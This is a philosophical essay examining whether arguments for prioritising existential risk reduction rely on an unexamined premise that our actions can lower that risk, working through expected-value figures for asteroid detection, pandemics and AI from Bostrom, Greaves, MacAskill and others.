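# Does the case for reducing existential risk assume that we can reduce it?

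## The argument and what it assumes about our power to act

Philosophers who write about the long-term future have a well-known argument for putting humanity's survival first. Far more people may live after us than have lived so far. If humanity dies out, or something else permanently ruins its prospects, those lives will never happen or will go much worse than they could have. So anyone who cares at all about future generations can do the most good by making such a disaster less likely. Critics object to the last step because working against a disaster, however bad, does no good unless it makes the disaster less likely. The argument therefore needs the premise that some action open to us now lowers the probability of disaster on balance, and its defenders have often given that premise no more than a clause.

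An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity (or its descendants), or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the notion in *Existential Risks* (2002). The second half of the definition covers futures that people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, compared these futures to a life sentence or severe brain damage. It added that a change of species need not be a catastrophe, so long as whatever comes after *Homo sapiens* lives well.

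The argument also relies on expected value, a standard way of comparing actions whose results are uncertain. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue attempt that has a one in ten chance of saving fifty people, and otherwise saves nobody, has an expected value of five lives saved.

### From Parfit to Bostrom

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked his readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, he thought, see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars is very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old,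 so the last 1% carry nearly all of human history with them. If the whole of that possible history lasted a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion come to about 0.4 seconds.)

Parfit expected two groups with little else in common to agree. Classical utilitarians, who measure outcomes by the sum of happiness, would regret the loss of future happiness. Others see little value in mere sums of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would regret the loss of future achievements. Parfit thought the greatest of these might come in ethics without religion, which few people had studied systematically before about 1960.

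All of this concerns how bad an outcome would be, so the comparison of the three outcomes holds whether or not a voter, a donor or a foundation can make the war less likely. Parfit does say that we now could destroy mankind, and people who can start a war can also refrain from starting it. But that power belongs to humanity as a whole, or to the few who command the weapons, so his remark doesn't imply that any given voter, donor or foundation can reduce the risk.

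In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) drew practical advice from this idea about value. He observed that stars are burning unused when an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people with good lives. Every delay in settling the universe therefore means that fewer such people will ever live, with more than ten trillion lives lost per second on his most cautious estimate. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that utilitarians should focus on safety rather than on speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to shift the date of settlement by more than years or decades. Such a delay would lose a tiny fraction of the potential value, while a catastrophe would lose all of it, so reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

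Bostrom's conclusion is conditional. He wrote that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on the probability that settlement eventually happens, this will outweigh their effect on when it happens. In the next sentence he drops the condition and tells utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be their "priority number one, two, three and four". The condition deserved more attention, because without it his own figures favor hastening settlement instead. If nothing we do changes the probability of eventual settlement, we can influence only the date, and a utilitarian who brings it forward by one second does more good than any ordinary charity could.

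Later in the same paper, Bostrom does ask what a person can achieve. He considers "person-affecting" utilitarians, whose obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist, and for whom the absence of further generations is not in itself a loss. If nobody alive today will live to enjoy a settled universe, extinction is bad on this view because it cuts some forty years from each of six billion lives (the population when he wrote). That puts it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Bostrom says that which problem such a person should work on then depends on detailed calculations about where he is best placed to contribute. So when the stakes are similar to those of familiar disasters, effectiveness decides the matter. Bostrom skips those calculations for utilitarians who count all possible lives, presumably because he thinks any effect is enough when the stakes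 are so large.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value on many theories of value. He proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, by which people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He did not offer it as an absolute principle, since people have other moral ends too. But maxipok ranks actions only by their effect on this probability, so it gives no guidance to someone whose options all leave the probability unchanged.

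### The argument in steps

With the premise about means written out, the argument runs:

1. A future life has some weight *w* against a present life, and *w* is greater than zero.
2. The expected number of future lives, *N*, is vast.
3. An existential catastrophe would forfeit those lives.
4. Some action open to us now lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by Δp, on balance.
5. We should rank our options by their expected value.
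6. Therefore the action in premise 4 is the best thing we can do.

Premise 1 does not require *w* to equal one, so defenders can address the argument to anyone who cares at all about future generations. Someone who counts a future life at a tenth of a present one only divides the total by ten, and *N* may be large enough for that to make no practical difference. The argument does not apply to people who give no weight to whether future generations exist, but Parfit thought they were badly wrong. In an article published after his death, Parfit (2017) attacked principles which imply that having no future people would be no worse because there would be nobody for whom it was worse. He replied that it would probably be very much worse, given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years. The argument also assumes that the future would be good on balance. Bostrom thought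 this a modest assumption, but Kruus, in *Axiological Cluelessness*, thinks we may be in no position to make it.

Premises 1 to 5 combine into a simple product. Measured in present lives, the expected gain from an action that lowers the risk is

*w* × *N* × Δp.

If *w* is one tenth, *N* is a trillion and Δp is one in a million, the product is 100,000 present lives, a very good return on most budgets. If Δp is zero, the product is zero, even if *w* rises to one and *N* to a trillion trillion. People can come to care more about the future, or discover that it could hold more people than anyone had supposed, without learning anything about whether a given action helps.

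Δp can also be negative. It is the net change in probability after subtracting any harm the action does, and well-meant actions can raise the risk. The Future of Humanity Institute gives the example of a great effort to halt technological progress, which would probably fail and could easily leave existential risk higher than before because of the disruption and conflict that came with it. If Δp is minus one in a million, the figures above give an expected loss of 100,000 lives. A large *N* increases the expected loss from a mistake by exactly as much as it increases the expected gain from success, so it cannot be a reason to act before one knows the sign of Δp.

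### What matters most and what is best to do

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to conclude that existential risk matters most, in the sense that no other loss we face would be as great. To conclude that working to reduce it is the best thing we can do, we also need premises 4 and 5.

A catastrophe that nobody can prevent shows the gap. Physicists have described a possible event called vacuum decay, in which a region of space drops into a lower energy state and the change spreads at close to the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. If it reached the Earth, it would be an existential catastrophe, and by premises 1 to 3 it would be as bad as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Yet no charity works on vacuum decay, and nobody reproaches philanthropists for that, because there is nothing they could fund that would help.

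Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill separate an axiological version, which concerns how good the results of our options are, from a deontic version, which concerns what we ought to do. Though it concerns only value, the axiological version still assumes that some of our decisions have foreseeable effects on the far future, because those effects could not otherwise be the decisions' most important feature. Parfit's comparison of the three outcomes does not need this assumption, since he compares states of the world rather than anyone's options.

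Some philosophers sympathetic to Bostrom have found a different gap between what matters and what to do. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepts that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but he denies that Bostrom's reasoning favours reducing existential risk over other ways of affecting that potential. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, develop a similar complaint with a formula that extends the product above. They compare an action with a baseline on which one simply wastes the time or money. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe on the baseline and P₁ the probability given the action. Let K₀ and K₁ be the expected value of the future in each case if no catastrophe happens. Counting a future after catastrophe as worth nothing, the action improves expected value by

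(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. P₁ − P₀ is Δp, and K₀ corresponds to *w* × *N*. The second term is the gain from making the future better if humanity survives. In their example, small terrorist groups have acquired the means to kill everyone, and governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction by forming a strong world government. That government would also be more authoritarian and would lower the value of the future by 5% at all later times. If the future is worth 100 without it, the first term is +1 and the second is −5, so forming the world government does harm overall, even though it is the right choice according to maxipok.

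The formula matters for the premise about means because only the first term vanishes when Δp is zero. Somebody who cannot change the probability of catastrophe might still be able to change how well things go without one. MacAskill and Assadi grant that we can change that probability. They list this among the "fairly innocuous assumptions" that maxipok needs and say that they will not challenge it. That is reasonable, since they dispute a different assumption, that almost all futures are either very good or nearly worthless. But as a result, one of the most recent critiques of maxipok examines the premise about means no further than Bostrom did.

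### How strong the premise has to be

"Some action lowers the risk" can mean several things, and people who dispute the premise are often disputing different versions of it.

In its weakest form, the premise is only that such an action exists, which is hard to deny. The Future of Humanity Institute gives the example of mapping large asteroids. More money for this would probably cut the risk from asteroids by a modest fraction, and existential risk as a whole by a tiny amount, because asteroids pose little danger on the scale of a century. One example is enough to establish the weak premise, but it doesn't settle what most people should do, since a single good project may soon have all the money it can use. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney make a related point about longtermism in general. They say the standard arguments establish a minimal form of the view but not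 a more expansive one, on which there are many ways of improving the far future, these determine the value of our options in nearly every choice, and they will continue to do so even after substantial investment.

A stronger version is that the action lowers the risk by enough to beat the alternatives. This version requires a claim about tractability, which is how much of a problem an additional unit of money or work would solve. Suppose the same money spent on malaria nets would save *b* present lives and would not change existential risk. Then work on existential risk is better only if *w* × *N* × Δp is greater than *b*.

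Even that oversimplifies the comparison, because ordinary philanthropy may also change the risk. The Institute concedes that helping people in the usual ways probably alters the chance of war and oppression, the prospects for international cooperation and the speed of technological change, so it declines to call the advantage of asteroid mapping obvious. If the nets lower the probability of existential catastrophe by some amount Δq, the condition becomes *w* × *N* × (Δp − Δq) > *b*. When *N* is vast, *b* hardly matters, and the comparison depends almost entirely on which action lowers the risk more, which we can't tell from the charities' names.

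Even if some action would lower the risk, we may not be able to tell which one. Suppose ten programmes cost the same, and one would lower the risk by one in a thousand while the others would have no effect. If no available evidence distinguishes them, a donor who picks at random gets an expected reduction of one in ten thousand. If one of the other nine would instead raise the risk by one in a thousand, the expected reduction falls to zero, even though the list still includes a programme that would lower the risk. A donor who ranks options by expected value has to use the Δp that the evidence supports, so premise 4 doesn't help that donor until somebody can say which programmes are more likely to lower the risk.

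Finally, the benefit has to last. Delaying a catastrophe from 2050 to 2060 lowers the probability that it happens before 2055, but not the probability that it eventually happens. The delay would benefit people who lived in those ten years, but it would not secure the vast future of premise 2. The same problem arises if humanity escapes one danger and then succumbs to another a century later. *N* is an expected number, so a proper estimate of it already includes the chance that something else goes wrong afterwards, and anyone who thinks the coming centuries will be dangerous has to make *N* smaller. Bostrom's condition in 2003 was an effect on the probability of *eventual* colonisation, which is the right quantity for the argument but much harder to change than the risk over the next decade.

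### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom partly acknowledged the gap in the abstract of his 2013 paper, where he says that the issues around human extinction remain poorly understood. The Institute is franker in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It says there is "probably much" that societies and individuals could do, but knowledge of what those actions are, and of which are most cost-effective, is "very limited" because hardly anyone has studied the matter. It therefore recommends funding research first.

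In these remarks, Bostrom in effect accepts that useful actions exist but admits that we mostly can't identify them. He made them in the early 2010s, when the field was very small, and our knowledge may have improved since. But he did not soften his ranking. He thought existential risk could still take priority even if we knew very little about how to reduce it, because he took *N* to be so large that even a minute Δp would outweigh the good any ordinary project could do.

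## The view that almost any reduction in risk is enough

Bostrom admits how little we know about lowering existential risk, but he still ranks it first because he calculates that even a tiny reduction would save a great many lives in expectation. In his 2013 paper, he takes Parfit's figure of a billion years for how long Earth will stay habitable and supposes that a billion people at a time could live on it sustainably. That makes room for at least 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) human lives of normal length. If some action cut existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one chance in a hundred million, the expected gain would be as large as saving a hundred million people for certain.

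This is his most conservative estimate, since it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including such minds raises his lower bound to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Bostrom gives that bound only a 1% chance of being correct, and calculates that reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. This understates his case, because his inputs actually give a result ten billion times larger. An error of that size would invalidate most cost-benefit analyses, but here the reduction in risk is worth far more than a billion lives with either figure.

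Bostrom says one might therefore argue that "even the tiniest reduction of existential risk" is worth more than the certain provision of any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives. This argument requires the larger of his estimates of the number of future lives. If there are 10¹⁶ future lives, the cut of one in a hundred million is worth only 100 million lives, which is less than the billion that could be saved for certain.

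Bostrom also gives every future life full weight in his calculations, so *w* is one. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. He adds that one could relax these assumptions, and when *N* is large they can be relaxed a great deal. If a future life had a trillionth of the weight of a present one, the equivalent of 10³⁸ present lives would still be at stake on the larger estimate, even after allowing for its 1% chance of being correct.

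Beckstead defended a broader claim in his doctoral thesis, also from 2013. According to Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, he claimed that the most important thing is to choose whatever has the best expected effect on how our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. This makes the premise about means easier to satisfy, because both preventing extinction and making a lasting improvement in how people live would count. The claim also sets no minimum size for the effect, which can be tiny provided the future is large enough for it to outweigh everything else at stake.

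### The objection that our influence fades

Greaves and Tarsney point out that Bostrom reaches his conclusion without considering any figures for the cost-effectiveness of the available measures. Greaves and MacAskill try to supply some. In their 2019 draft, they say the most serious objection to their view is "the intractability objection", that we may be unable to influence the distant future to any significant degree. Under what they call the washing-out hypothesis, the difference an action makes shrinks so fast with time that its effects over the next century or so account for most of its value. They accept this hypothesis for trivial decisions, such as whether to click one's fingers.

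The hypothesis concerns effects that we can foresee. Even small acts have consequences that never die away. A pedestrian who waits before crossing the road may change who meets whom, and so which children are born and who descends from them. But the pedestrian can't tell whether waiting will make the distant future better or worse, so knowing that it will make a difference doesn't help them decide.

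A calculation in the 2019 draft shows that very little foreseeable influence has to last for the distant future to dominate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that civilisation lasts another billion years at a constant population. We can then expect at least ten million years of future, 100,000 times as long as the coming century. An action would match the best short-term option if its average benefit per year over that future were one hundred-thousandth of the short-term option's average benefit per year over this century. Greaves and MacAskill call that a very low bar. But the average is taken over ten million years, and most good works have no foreseeable effect on nearly all of those years, so an action needs lasting effects to meet it.

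Greaves and MacAskill describe how an action could have such effects in the 2021 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which was later published as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). They treat each fully detailed condition the world could be in at a single moment as a point in a space, and history as a path through that space. A persistent state is a region where the path, once it has entered, can be expected to stay for an extremely long time. Suppose there are two such regions, one much better than the other, and the world has not yet settled into either but might do so in the foreseeable future. If we can do something now that changes the probability of ending up in the better one, later events are unlikely to undo the effect.

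Human extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill also count humanity's existence as a persistent state, because they expect us to last a very long time despite the risks. This fits their description less neatly, because we are already in that state. An action that prevents extinction keeps us there, and how much it achieves depends on how long we would then survive. They also discuss other persistent states in which people or their successors survive. For example, a dictator might use advanced artificial intelligence to suppress every rival, then hand power to a machine that pursued his goals for as long as civilisation lasted.

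The scheme explains how an effect could last, but not whether we can have one. Its final condition, that we can do something now to change the probabilities, is the premise about means again. Greaves and MacAskill treat it as an empirical question. They need only one example to answer it, and do not have to show that many ways of lowering the risk work or say which is best. They measure every option against a baseline on which the money is wasted. If one option has a far greater expected benefit for the distant future than the best short-term charity has for the present, then the best option overall must also owe most of its value to the distant future, because short-term benefits could account for only a small part of its value.

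### What an asteroid search buys

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions as their short-term benchmark. The nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They admit that some more speculative project might do better in the short term, but they think their argument would hold even if the benchmark were many more lives per $100. They count only the nets' near-term benefits and leave open the possibility, which they consider unlikely, that bednets are also the best way to improve the distant future.

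Greaves and MacAskill's most carefully quantified example on the other side is the search for large asteroids. NASA's Spaceguard Survey began in 1996 and had cost $71 million by 2012. By then it had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre across and, over 99% of the sky, every asteroid at least ten kilometres across. They cite an estimate that being nearly certain of finding any remaining ten-kilometre asteroids would cost at most another $1.2 billion.

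To work out what that money would buy, they combine the following figures:

- The remaining chance that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 150 million.
- If one did hit, humanity would have a 1% chance of dying out.
- If astronomers saw it coming, attempts to deflect it and to prepare shelters and food stocks would remove 5% of that extinction risk.

Multiplying these gives a reduction in extinction risk of 1 in 300 billion for the whole programme, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ for every $100. With their main estimate of *N*, 10²⁴, each $100 saves about 300,000 lives in expectation, roughly ten million times as many as the same money would save if spent on bednets.

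The 1% and the 5% are assumptions that Greaves and MacAskill took from an earlier report. They describe them as fairly conservative, but humanity has never been through an impact of this kind, so nobody has much to check them against. This hardly matters on the main estimate, where the search would still save about 3,000 lives per $100 if both numbers were ten times too high. With a smaller *N*, such uncertainties can decide the comparison with bednets. Their 2019 draft cited Jason Matheny's estimate that spending $20 billion on asteroid defence would save 8 billion life-years, on what the draft called extremely conservative assumptions about humanity's future. That is $2.50 per life-year, far cheaper than bednets. Two years later, on the most conservative of their new estimates of *N*, Greaves and MacAskill found further asteroid detection much less cost-effective than bednets.

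They consider asteroids one of the easier opportunities to quantify, not the best one. They give a similar estimate for pandemics, and a much more favourable one for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI systems that greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain. For AI, they admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence and rely on judgement. They suppose that there is at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. Each $100 would then lower the risk by one in a trillion, over three million times as much as the asteroid search does. If they are right, this spending beats bednets even with a fairly small *N*. But assuming that $1 billion would prevent 1% of the catastrophes already assumes the premise about means, and they have less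 evidence for this figure than for any of the others.

### The break-even point

We can turn these figures around and ask how effective an action has to be. To match bednets, $100 must lower the risk by

Δp = 0.025 / (*w* × *N*).

The answer depends heavily on *N*. The second and third columns below give future lives full weight (*w* = 1). The last column shows how far *w* could fall before bednets became a better option than the asteroid search. Greaves and MacAskill use three of the values of *N*, and 10¹⁶ is Bostrom's figure for an Earth that stays habitable for a billion years.

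| Expected future lives (*N*) | Fall in risk per $100 needed to match bednets | Lives saved per $100 of asteroid search | Lowest *w* at which the search wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 280,000 | about 1 in 11 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.28 | about 1 in 11 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0028 | loses even at *w* = 1 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000028 | loses even at *w* = 1 |

Whether concern for future generations justifies the asteroid search depends on how many future people one expects. If *N* is 10²⁴, someone who counts a future life as a millionth of a present one should still prefer the search, which would save the equivalent of 0.28 present lives per $100. People who say that any concern for future generations is enough have this kind of case in mind. But if *N* is 10¹⁶, the search saves only about 0.003 lives per $100, even for someone who cares about future people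 exactly as much as present ones, and bednets save roughly nine times as many.

The search breaks even when *w* × *N* is about 9 × 10¹⁶. Just below that point, whether it beats bednets depends on the guesses about asteroids. If an impact had a 10% chance of causing extinction instead of 1%, the search would save 0.028 lives per $100 with *N* at 10¹⁶, slightly more than bednets. So claims that "any reduction" in risk or "any concern" for the future is enough assume a very large *N*. They are nearly true if *N* is 10²⁴ or more, but false for a real, competently run programme if *N* is what Bostrom called a conservative figure.

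### How sure a sceptic has to be

The argument therefore depends heavily on whether 10²⁴ is a reasonable expectation. Greaves and MacAskill take their scenarios from a report by Toby Newberry. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammalian species, about 10¹⁴ people are still to come. If it settles the solar system, the number is 10²⁷, and if it spreads across the Milky Way, 10³⁶. These figures include only biological people, and counting conscious computers would raise them.

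Since *N* is an average weighted by probability, it depends mostly on the largest scenarios. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves *N*. Adding a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for a hundred million years to a forecast of 10 billion per century for a million years multiplies *N* by about a hundred. To keep *N* below the asteroid search's break-even point, the solar-system scenario would need a probability of less than about one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill think that such confidence is unreasonable when there is no known scientific obstacle to space settlement. They ask readers to imagine learning that our descendants had spread across many solar systems, and to compare their surprise with how they would feel on winning the lottery.

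That is a good argument against dismissing space settlement outright. It is less clear that it determines *N*, because the large figures depend on more than settlement. Newberry's solar-system scenario also assumes that civilisation lasts ten billion years with a population close to the maximum the solar system can support. Few of us have any practice in telling a one in a million chance of all this from a one in a trillion chance, yet *N* is a million times larger in the first case. Greaves and MacAskill include their lower estimates partly because they sympathise with readers who do not want the case to rest on tiny probabilities of highly speculative futures, and they say that how one treats very small probabilities may be essential to their argument.

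Similar reasoning applies to Δp, and the view is most persuasive here. Suppose a $100 million programme almost certainly does nothing. An expert gives it a one in a million chance of working, and thinks it would lower the risk by one in a million if it did. Its expected effect is a reduction of one in a trillion, or 10⁻¹⁸ per $100. With *N* at 10²⁴, that is worth a million lives per $100. To prefer bednets, the expert would have to be far surer that the programme is useless, and it is hard to see what evidence could make anyone that sure. Bostrom makes the related point that when a scientific analysis gives a catastrophe an extremely small probability, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden flaw may easily be much greater. An analysis which concludes that a programme has no effect can be flawed too.

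However, the flaw could lie in either direction. If the expert also gives the programme a one in a million chance of backfiring and raising the risk by one in a million, the expected effect is zero, however large *N* is. Similarly, the asteroid search reduces the risk by only 1 in 300 billion, so it would do more harm than good if learning to deflect asteroids added more than 1 in 300 billion to the chance that somebody uses the technique to destroy humanity. Bostrom also says that the indirect effect of saving a billion lives on existential risk would almost certainly outweigh the direct benefit, and might be "positive or negative".

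Greaves and Tarsney suggest a more cautious way to handle such small numbers. Where the evidence is ambiguous, perhaps we should start with some confidence that any given choice has only an extremely small effect on humanity's long-term prospects, and let weak arguments move us very little. This would be a sensible check on optimistic estimates. But if *N* is 10²⁴, the effect would have to be less than about 10⁻²⁶ per $100 for bednets to do more good, and it is doubtful that caution alone could justify a figure that low.

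Greaves and MacAskill conclude that an objection on grounds of intractability requires very strong claims. Every option open to society must have a negligible effect on the expected value of the far future. It must also be nearly certain that no better option will appear later, and that research could not discover one. This answers people who say that nothing will ever help. It is also a partial reply to those who say only that we cannot yet tell what helps, since they would have to explain why further study could not tell us. But the argument concerns all the options open to a whole society. It doesn't show that any given project is effective, or how much money the effective ones can absorb.

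### After the first good opportunity

Greaves and Tarsney take up this last issue. For the sake of argument, they accept the standard case for longtermism, including the claim that society can significantly reduce the risks from technology. They think this case supports a minimal form of longtermism, on which philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources towards existential risks from technology, perhaps less than 2% of world GDP. On the expansive form, the far future would still determine which options are best even if people had already devoted more than half of world GDP to improving it. The standard argument relies on estimates of what additional money would achieve at present levels of spending, which don't show how quickly returns would fall as spending grew.

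The asteroid figures show how quickly risk reduction per dollar can fall. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the original Spaceguard Survey lowered extinction risk by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100. Spending another $1.2 billion to finish the search would lower it by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ per $100, about 1,800 times less. If *N* is 10¹⁴ and future lives count fully, the original survey saved 0.05 lives per $100, twice as many as bednets, while finishing the search would save about 1/900 as many as bednets. Once astronomers have found all the large asteroids, spending more on the search would not lower the risk at all, however many people the future may hold.

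After paying for the rest of the asteroid search, a donor with more to spend would have to find something else to fund. World GDP is over $100 trillion a year, so 2% of it would pay for the rest of the search more than 1,500 times over. Greaves and Tarsney look at several other ways to improve the distant future and find that the case for many of them is much more speculative. Faster economic growth, for instance, might shorten a dangerous period in history, but it might also give people powerful technologies when they are less ready to use them well, and Greaves and Tarsney cannot say whether it would raise or lower the risk on balance. Enormous numbers of talented people have tried to improve humanity's moral values for thousands of years, often in opposite directions, and any improvement might not last. Greaves and Tarsney warn that the label "longtermist" can lead people to overrate hopeless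 projects by grouping them with the valuable work of reducing technological risks.

Bostrom's reasoning suggests a reply called the "appeal to astronomical stakes". If the future is large enough, almost any change an action makes to the probability of catastrophe will outweigh the action's short-term effects, so falling returns might never fall far enough to matter. But this reasoning applies to nearly everything else we do. An expensive breakfast leaves a person with less to save or give away, and a nutritious one may make her more productive at work, so even the choice of breakfast might depend on its effect on humanity's survival. Greaves and Tarsney answer that one can accept the standard argument without going so far. Someone may think that the best work on existential risk beats short-term charity by a factor of ten or a hundred, instead of many billions. In that case, ordinary considerations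 may well outweigh the faint effects of everyday choices on that risk, and large further spending to reduce it may stop being worthwhile. With *N* at 10¹⁸ and full weight for future lives, the remaining asteroid search beats bednets by a factor of about eleven, and a second fall in returns like the one after Spaceguard would erase that advantage.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument depends on how neglected this work is. They ask whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the most valuable projects for the long term, and answer, "We aren't sure." They claim that the world currently spends far less than it should.

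## The view that risk reduction pays for itself on ordinary terms

Other writers agree that the world spends too little on preventing catastrophes, but they try to show this without counting 10²⁴ future people. They use cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to decide whether a road barrier or a pollution rule is worth its price. A measure passes if the harm it is expected to prevent is worth more than the measure costs. With only a few billion lives at stake, a tiny reduction in risk is worth very little, so these writers have to say how large the reduction is.

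### Posner's price for extinction

The American judge Richard Posner applied the method to four dangers in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004): asteroid impacts, accidents in particle accelerators, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. According to *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, Posner held that simple cost-benefit reasoning is useful even when the probabilities are little better than guesses, and that it shows we should be doing substantially more about all four.

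Posner valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion, according to a hostile review in Mises Daily, or a little under $100,000 for each person alive at the time. Multiplying this by the annual chance of extinction gives an expected annual loss, which is the most that complete protection would be worth for that year. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, also used annual figures for tsunamis. Better emergency services would have saved many of the people who died in the Indian Ocean tsunami, probably for less than the average losses from such waves. Moving people away from the coast would save even more lives, but in most places it would cost more each year than it was worth.

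The accelerator case shows how much depends on the probability. Colliding nuclei might in theory create a "strangelet", a particle that would convert the matter around it into more of the same until the Earth was a ball about 100 metres across. Around the time a new collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, a team there calculated that the chance was at most 1 in 500,000 per year. A team at CERN, the European laboratory, put the limit at 1 in 500 million. At Posner's price, the expected loss is at most $1.2 billion a year on the Brookhaven figure and $1.2 million on CERN's, and a collider might be worth running at one of those costs and not at the other. (Most experts thought the accident vanishingly unlikely.)

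A collider that is switched off can't cause the accident, so an analyst doesn't have to estimate how well the remedy works. With bioterrorism, an analyst has to estimate both the risk and the effect of the remedy. Parson was persuaded by Posner's case for taking each danger more seriously, but thought it relied on separate arguments for each one. He judged the general framework thin and unevenly applied. For example, Posner did not try to estimate the probabilities for abrupt climate change.

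### Asteroids again, with and without the future

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, costed a plan to find dangerous asteroids over the next century and deflect them if necessary. This is the source of the figure of $2.50 per life-year that Greaves and MacAskill cited. Matheny supposed that humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, which gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years, and that the system would be 50% effective. To save 8 billion life-years for $20 billion, the chance of an extinction-level impact during the century must then be about one in a million:

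1.6 × 10¹⁶ × 0.000001 × 0.5 = 8 billion.

Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact from past impacts and from the objects they have tracked, but the 50% figure is an assumption. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* later used the same figure for a different programme, which would monitor smaller asteroids and test a deflection for $250 million a year. Reuse like this can make an assumed effect seem better supported, even though nobody has measured anything in the meantime.

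Matheny assumes a future with far fewer than 10²⁴ lives, but those future lives still account for nearly all the value in his estimate. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a rough estimate published online, calculates that people now alive would lose 247 billion life-years if everyone died tomorrow, or about 32 years for each of 7.6 billion people. With that figure in place of Matheny's 1.6 × 10¹⁶, his system costs about $160,000 per life-year. Health services in rich countries usually regard anything under $100,000 as reasonable. The cost per life-year would be even higher if the asteroid came late in the century, because many people alive today would already have died of other causes.

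The case on ordinary terms is better for smaller asteroids, which hit more often. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, looked back at the search for asteroids between one and ten kilometres across and divided its cost by three numbers multiplied together:

- a 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact in a century, from the historical record;
- 1.9 billion deaths if it happened, based on a NASA report that expected such an impact to kill a quarter of humanity;
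- a 1 in 20 chance that advance warning would avert the damage.

At a total of $600 million, this comes to about $31,600 per life saved. Newberry calls the 1 in 20 a placeholder and notes that nobody has ever averted an impact. But American government agencies will spend around $9 million to prevent one expected death, so the search would meet that standard even if the true chance were 1 in 2,000. It would still be less cost-effective than the best charities, which Newberry says can save a life for about $3,500.

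He estimates that finding the remaining asteroids of this size would cost $75,000 per life saved. This assumes that the work could bring expected deaths close to zero, and it leaves out the 1 in 20. That is too generous, because finding an asteroid does not deflect it, and learning that none is coming doesn't save anybody. Including the 1 in 20 raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life, which the agencies would still accept.

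### Three estimates for pandemics

Pandemic risk is much harder to estimate. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) tried three approaches and described them all as rough.

The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophes. The median participant gave a 0.05% chance that a natural pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance that an engineered one would.

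The second began with research that makes viruses more dangerous. A detailed risk assessment had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure they admit is "somewhat arbitrary".

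For the third, they extrapolated from past attacks and wars. Both become rarer in a regular way as the death toll rises. Attacks with biological and chemical weapons become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, so about 14 in a million should kill more than five billion people. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on that scale would end in extinction. A similar calculation for wars gave a somewhat lower risk. No attack or war has come near five billion deaths, so the extrapolation goes far beyond the data.

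Millett and Snyder-Beattie chose as their remedy a programme to bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards, which would cost about $250 billion for a century of protection. The World Bank had estimated that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that it would cut the risk of extinction by only 1% of its existing level, because anyone who built a disease capable of killing everyone would probably design it to defeat medical countermeasures.

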